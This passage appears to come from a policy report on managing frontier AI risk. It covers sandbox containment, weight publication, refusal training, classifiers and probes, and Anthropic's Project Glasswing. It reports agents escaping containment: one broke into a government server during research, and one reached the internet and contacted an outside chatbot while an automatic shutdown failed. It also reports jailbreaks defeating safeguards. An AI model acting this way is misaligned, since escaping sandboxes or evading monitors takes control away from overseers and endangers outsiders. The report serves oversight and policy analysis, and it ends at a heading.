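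Isolation is harder to combine with a useful test. Agents need software packages and other materials to work realistically, and any connection that supplies them could let the agent out. A developer can put copies inside the sandbox, but it can't copy the whole internet, so the test may understate what an agent could do with a live connection.

The Medicare breach has less to do with this dilemma. The agent's task was to research health spending, and judging that research did not require seeing the agent break into a government server. A developer that trains unreleased agents on the live internet exposes outsiders to risk even if it never runs a cyber test.

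### Comparison with laboratory biosafety

Biologists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped to develop, and each has its own requirements for equipment, buildings and working practices. Level 1 covers microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 covers some of the deadliest, such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory chooses the level before it starts work, based on the microbe and the planned procedure. If an experiment might make a virus more contagious, the laboratory has to prepare for that result from the start, because stronger containment afterwards would come too late.

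OpenAI reported that it had balanced security against usefulness in the sandbox controls, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding could easily be out of date for a new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its next model will hack about as well as the last one and a 20% chance that it will be far better. The sandbox would reliably contain a model like the last one but would fail half the time against a far better one. Most likely nothing goes wrong, but the chance of an escape is still 10%. A developer following the biosafety principle would build the sandbox to contain the far better model.

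Unlike a virus, an AI agent may search for gaps in its containment, trying thousands of approaches and passing on what works to other agents. Developers also know less about what they are containing than biologists usually do, because they run the test partly to find out what the model can do. They could start with strict isolation and relax it if the model proves weak, but their results would be less realistic at first. AI is easier to contain in one respect, because a developer can stop an escaped agent by switching off the model behind it, provided that no copy of the weights has left the developer's systems, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread.

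*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the CDC's biosafety levels, and specify safeguards for each. Independent examiners would check that companies complied. Such a scale would help outsiders most if it applied from the start of training instead of from release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. But the biosafety levels are based on decades of experience with infections, and there is no comparable record of which sandboxes can contain which models.

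### OpenAI's new containment measures

OpenAI began to tighten its controls soon after the Hugging Face incident. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported stricter environments for some training and tests, and wider monitoring of models that use tools. These measures did not stop a research model in a restricted training environment from getting limited internet access on 20 September and contacting an outside chatbot for help with a question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

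After pausing its most advanced training, OpenAI announced in October that frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research models now run behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what they may do, a virtual machine that separates them from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Monitoring alerts the security team and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

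OpenAI also built a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models stop producing output.

A working halt system could have ended the September run about 18 minutes after the problem began, even if OpenAI had waited for a person to acknowledge the alert. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June decided to let the test continue. Automatic stops reduce the dependence on human judgement, but only for behaviour that the monitoring detects.

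### Evidence that the changes are enough

The best evidence for the new barriers comes from OpenAI's own attempts to break them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the containment before it resumed frontier training. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find such gaps in a deliberate exercise than to learn of them from an outsider's security team. But the results show that careful engineers had left gaps even after two earlier escapes, and today's models may miss gaps that a more capable successor would find.

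Outsiders have less evidence to judge by. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, which is a different task from checking the containment OpenAI built afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI's goal is for these documents to amount to a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though it acknowledged that making such arguments as rigorous for AI would be hard.

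The strictest isolation also ends before the public can use a model. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before this step, keeps filters in place and monitors everything the model produces, but it no longer relies mainly on isolation. A mistake at this stage could harm people outside the company.

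## Publishing a model's weights

OpenAI stopped all work on its research prototype when it learned what the model had done at Hugging Face. It could do so because the weights were still on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this option, which no other way of releasing a model requires.

### What a developer gives up

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), examines the consequences of publishing a model's weights. According to the report, a developer can delete a published model from a website, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a system in which users send each other pieces of a file, so there is no central server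 to shut down.

The developer also can't monitor how people use their copies or add filters later, and users can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, or weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while adapting the model to harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change.

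A licence gives a developer little control over how others use a model once its weights are published. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway, as Özcan and colleagues recount.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Even rounded to four bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Many users therefore have to rent servers, and a data-centre company could refuse to run a particular model if it knew what its customers were running.

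### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The debate about publishing language models began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could continue a text for several paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released two larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

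OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported that readers found the model's text convincing, that a detection program recognised about 95% of it, and that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. Meanwhile, two computer science graduates built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's caution kept the capability from the public for about six months.

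The lack of misuse didn't show that OpenAI had been wrong to wait, since nobody could have known the result in advance. It was also weak evidence about later models, which write much better than GPT-2 did.

Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan. Two US senators wrote to Meta that the leak could lead to spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Programmers soon got the smallest version running on laptops. In July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

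The leak caused no known disaster. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model, though they warned against treating this as proof of safety. By late 2026, however, Britain's NCSC counted cheap open models among the reasons that cyberattacks had become less expensive.

LLaMA's release also showed that giving weights to many trusted people can amount to publishing them. Each recipient could copy the whole file, so one leak was enough to make the weights public.

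### The marginal-risk test

Critics and supporters of open models often agree that a model could help a criminal but disagree about whether to publish its weights, partly because they disagree about what to compare the model with. Marginal risk is the harm that publication makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. NTIA counts closed models and smaller open models among those tools.

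Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at coding, and worries that criminals will use it to break into hospitals. It could apply the test as follows:

1. Describe the attackers and what they are trying to do.
2. List the tools they already have, including older open models and any hosted models whose safeguards they can get past.
3. Estimate how often they succeed with those tools.
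4. Estimate how often they would succeed with the new model after removing its safeguards.
5. Multiply the difference by the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

In the invented figures below, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $2 million of damage, and 8% of attempts would succeed with the new model.

| Best open model already available | Success rate before publication | Extra successes per year | Extra damage per year |
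|---|---|---|---|
| None that helps much | 5% | 30 | $60 million |
| A slightly weaker one | 7% | 10 | $20 million |
| An equal one | 8% | 0 | None |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the harm from publishing it ranges from $60 million a year to nothing. If nobody else has published a comparable model but someone will in six months, the developer is responsible for only half a year of extra damage, or $30 million. The developer should also count the benefits to defenders. If hospitals used the model to prevent 20 of the 30 extra break-ins, the net damage in the first row would fall to $20 million a year.

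The baseline for judging marginal risk changes whenever someone publishes a stronger model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within weeks, NIST (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed the same attack in one of ten attempts. The practice network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company. But a marginal-risk assessment from June would have been out of date by August.

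A moving baseline can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose five developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the criminals' success rate by one percentage point, adding $20 million of damage a year. A rule that blocked only models adding more than $25 million would allow all five, though together they would add $100 million. A fixed baseline, which some companies use to measure uplift, would show the total.

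The baseline can also fall. Old weights remain available, but they become less useful to attackers as software owners fix the flaws those models can find.

NTIA used marginal risk as its standard in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and be ready to act. It acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had built or published the dangerous model. NTIA's conclusion is now more than two years old and concerned much weaker models than today's.

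### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026, amid talk of a US ban, Microsoft posted an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by early August. The list includes Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing power, or build products on downloadable models, so they would lose business if a ban passed. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

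Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that a ban would be the wrong response. Open models let a start-up or university use advanced AI without training it, and they give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company or worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw the model.

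Some of these benefits reach people commercial developers tend to neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants without an internet connection.

Independent researchers also need a model's weights to study how it works internally. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some of the institute's own safety research depends on this access. Outsiders can examine a hosted model only as far as its developer permits, and OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach shows how long a developer's problems can stay hidden.

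Open models also help people defend themselves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, safeguards on hosted models blocked the company's investigators, who then finished their work with GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source programmers and small security teams, who would otherwise depend on a few closed developers.

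Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", doubt that restrictions can work for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they estimate that restrictions would delay public access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to license open models, restrict hosted ones and keep adding controls as the technology improved. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail and society would be unprepared.

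They propose investing instead in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cybersecurity, this would include using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. For biology, it would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience was the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

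Their argument has some historical support. Free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have existed for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that defenders made them a standard part of their work. But those programs mostly find flaws, while the latest models can also turn flaws into complete attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms were new, teenagers could bring down some of the largest websites.

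### The case for restriction

The case for restricting publication starts from the fact that developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them. If they withhold a model that turns out to be safe, they can still publish it later. Waiting is therefore valuable when a few more weeks of testing might reveal a serious danger, although users lose the model's benefits in the meantime.

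Attackers may also be able to use a new model sooner than defenders, even if defenders eventually gain more from public access. A criminal can start on the day of publication, while a hospital may need months to approve the model, use it to find flaws in its systems and install the fixes.

Publishing a model's weights also worsens the externality, because a developer that publishes the weights is even less likely than one that hosts the model to learn of misuse or to pay for the harm it causes.

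Safety practices differ greatly between developers, so the least careful one may decide what the public can download. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and strengthened its protections. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model. Özcan and colleagues note that by July, R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General scores don't show that R1 was as dangerous, but the two companies had applied different standards to models of similar overall ability.

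Philosophers call a more general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold their models is only 35%, so at least one will probably publish even if most are careful.

This is an argument for common standards more than for a ban. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers under which most models would stay open. For models above a danger threshold, a developer could offer downloads only to verified researchers, or let them experiment in an environment that doesn't expose the weights. LLaMA's leak is a reason to prefer the controlled environment for the most dangerous models. Common standards would also have to cover developers in China, which publishes many of the strongest open models, and no international agreement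 currently covers them.

### Attempts to make publication safer

Developers have tried to build protections into the weights that survive publication. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

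The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also does little to limit hacking skill, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

Another approach leaves the capability in place and tries to make the protections hard to remove. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developers simulate harmful retraining while building the model and adjust the weights so that the model still lacks the dangerous ability after the simulated attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They found that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat the protections, so the original tests had made them look stronger than they were. Özcan and colleagues also describe such methods as early-stage.

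Tests in 2026 showed little sign of durable protections in leading models. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with their findings.

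If protections may not last, a developer can instead test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The trained version was weaker in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in each. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it didn't advance the frontier much, so OpenAI published gpt-oss.

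This applies the marginal-risk test to the version of the model that matters most to outsiders. However, OpenAI had to guess what attackers would do, and attackers can keep trying for years with methods that didn't exist when it ran the test. A developer could allow for this by refusing to publish a model that passes only narrowly.

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. It then published them under a licence with very few restrictions. Two weeks is enough to find some obvious problems, but many organisations take longer to install a fix.

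### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that matched a new open model's score and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. The most capable American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

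The lag in cyber ability is usually longer. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
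| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

These figures may understate how far open models lag. A developer can train a model on questions similar to those in public tests, which raises its score without making it equally good at new tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Companies may also have reached the same level earlier with models they did not release.

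Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. If they remain five months behind while closed models improve quickly, the public gets much stronger cyber tools each year.

### What withholding a capability buys

Withholding a model's weights does nothing for public safety if they are no more dangerous than those already available. If the model is well ahead, withholding them can keep the capability from many attackers roughly until open-weight models catch up, provided that nobody steals the weights and the safeguards on any hosted version hold. For cyber abilities, catching up currently takes about four to seven months.

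Those months are most useful if defenders get the model first. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before the release of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's owner writes a fix and they install it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 12,000 serious flaws and that software owners can repair 1,500 a month. A two-month lead would let them repair a quarter of the flaws before attackers got a comparable model, and a six-month lead would let them repair three quarters. If they could repair only 200 a month, even six months would leave 90% of the flaws open. Faster repair can therefore help more than a longer delay, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience. The two policies also work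 well together, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that restricting access may help in the short run.

Defenders can do less in a few months to prepare for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but new vaccines and laboratory controls often take much longer than the current lag. Withholding the weights would still postpone any attacks that depended on them. If the model would add $60 million of damage a year, as in the first row of the hospital example, each month of delay would avoid $5 million of damage even if defenders did nothing.

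When a developer withholds a model's weights, most people who want a coding assistant lose little, because they can use a hosted model. The loss is greater for a safety researcher who needs to see inside the model, a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, or a farmer without an internet connection. Many such users could work with a smaller or older open model, so a developer can often serve them without publishing its most dangerous one.

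## Limiting and monitoring access to hosted models

A developer can sell access to a model without releasing its weights. It then has to decide who may use the model, which requests to refuse and how closely to monitor its customers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this approach, in which the developer controls how users interact with a model to prevent them from using it harmfully or getting round the restrictions by altering or copying it.

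### Between secrecy and publication

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer that hands over the information can't control what people do with it. Researchers at Microsoft tried to limit the use of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This stopped people who couldn't replace the code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. A hosted model gives users the tool without the information, so the developer can allow some uses and block others.

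Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the release options between complete secrecy and complete publication in six levels, with examples from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | More and more of the model over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple page or app for questions and answers | Midjourney |
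| Cloud or API | Access from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM |

The more open a model is, the more easily outsiders can examine it, but the less control its developer has over misuse. Even when a model is hosted, customers can let others use it by sharing their passwords or screens. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

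### Training models to refuse

GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Data filtering works better for specialised facts than for skills such as hacking, so developers of hosted models rely heavily on the other four.

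Developers teach a model to refuse requests through further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says the usual methods are to fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals and to use reinforcement learning. For the latter, developers have people or another AI model choose the better of two answers, then train the model to give the preferred kind more often.

This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Users can therefore sometimes get a forbidden answer through a jailbreak, such as rewording the request, splitting it into steps or presenting it as something else. Developers can train the model to resist each new jailbreak, but heavy training of this kind may also make it refuse ordinary medical questions.

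### Monitoring requests and answers

Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model. A classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a limit, the system can block the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a person for review.

The simplest classifier is a language model prompted to check text for harmful content. This is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. A developer can instead train a smaller model on examples of permitted and forbidden text. Anthropic generates such examples from written rules. A trained classifier can check an answer while the main model is still generating it.

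Probes need even less computing power. A probe uses the numbers that the main model calculates while processing a request, rather than the text itself. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Some patterns in these numbers tend to accompany harmful requests, so a high total raises an alarm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes add very little delay, but they may miss unfamiliar or complicated cases, and developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

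All these methods make mistakes, and when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests they flag can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 0.95 harmful ones on average and flags about 100 harmless ones, or about 105 false flags for every harmful request it catches.

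The next table applies the same assumptions to a service that receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The strict classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the last row, a second classifier rechecks all the requests the first has flagged. Of these, it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False flags | False flags per catch |
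|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 105 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| Ordinary, then a second check | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 |

Reviewing all 10,000 false flags in the first row for five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. The second check makes human review affordable but lets through twice as many harmful requests. The second check would probably do worse in practice, because a harmless request that one classifier wrongly flags is likely to be wrongly flagged by another. For example, both could flag a security expert's request for a working attack because it looks much like a criminal's.

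A classifier produces fewer false flags for each harmful request it catches when harmful requests are more common. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the ordinary classifier would produce about one false flag per catch. A developer could therefore apply its strictest checks to risky groups, such as new accounts that ask for attack code.

Developers have a commercial reason to be lax, because wrongly flagging a harmless request annoys a paying customer, while a harmful request that goes undetected may hurt a stranger. Yet many users complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). So at least one developer has been willing to inconvenience its customers, whether from conscience or from fear of a scandal or new regulation.

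Classifiers that check one exchange at a time can also miss attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking steps or spread it over many accounts. To find these attackers, developers have to keep records and search them afterwards. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and acknowledges that this is a real drawback because some customers don't want their conversations stored.

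### Testing the safeguards before release

Evaluation before release covers both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers test the safeguards by red-teaming, in which people try to break through them. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) shows how to turn the results into an estimate of risk. The red team measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses that figure to estimate how much the model would still help attackers.

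Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year would use a model for an attack if it had no safeguards, and that finding a jailbreak takes 200 hours of skilled work. If only five of them persist, the safeguards stop 95% of the attempts. The risk may fall by less than 95%, though, because the most persistent attackers are probably also the most capable. If one of the five posts the jailbreak online, the other 95 people can use it with almost no effort, so the developer has to notice and block it quickly.

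Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and detect the ones that worked.

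Outsiders can't easily tell how well such measures work in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on this and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of selective release is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), published with the announcement, describes some of the flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete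 control of a machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement.

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because many people depend on their systems, so one repair can protect millions of users. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

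On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Red-teaming had been going on for weeks, so Anthropic was presumably still finishing the safeguards at the time of the announcement.

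Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had had models of this class since February, so it held them back from the public for about four months. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead over competitors as a result. He was answering a critic, and nobody can measure what an earlier release would have earned.

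On 12 June, soon after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. By August, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos 5 again. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

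### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people outside the programme, all members of a private online forum, had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the users showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. They reportedly did not use the model for hacking. This was probably the same incident as the contractors' two weeks of access that Anthropic discovered through an outside tip.

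The leak shows a drawback of widening access, since each added partner could let an outsider in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partner has a 1% chance per month of doing so. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. But Anthropic could at least cut off the intruders' access.

### What defenders achieved

The partners' most useful results came from software they could repair themselves. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

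Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The table shows how far the work had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
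| Fixed, out of those 530 | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but this average presumably covers only flaws already fixed, so it is likely to rise as slower projects finish. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

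Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. VulnCheck, a security company, questioned the model's severity ratings and described a set of findings with three false alarms, one harmless bug and one real vulnerability. Anthropic's own figures partly support this criticism, since experts confirmed only 62% of the flaws they checked as serious. But the experts found that 91% were real, so the single set VulnCheck describes is not typical.

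Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale, and holding Mythos back achieved less than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview has a bigger advantage in finding the most sophisticated ones and in turning flaws into attacks. There is outside evidence on attacks, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

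### When a head start helps

Early access protects users from a particular flaw only if

time to find it + time to check it + time to write a fix + time to install the fix < defenders' lead

Mythos Preview greatly shortens the time it takes to find a flaw and can help with writing the fix. Its partners' lead lasted about four months, from April until August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities. Suppose a partner found a flaw after one month, checked it in three weeks and wrote a fix in two. Users would then have about eight weeks to install it, which is plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too little for some hospital equipment. If the maintainer instead used the full 90 days, a flaw found on 22 May would have become public on 20 August, leaving users with almost no lead.

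A fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Users who are slow to install the fix may then be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security groups concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

CyberScoop describes a shortage of people to write and install fixes, which a stronger model only partly relieves. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on a weaker, publicly available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

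### Checking who the customers are

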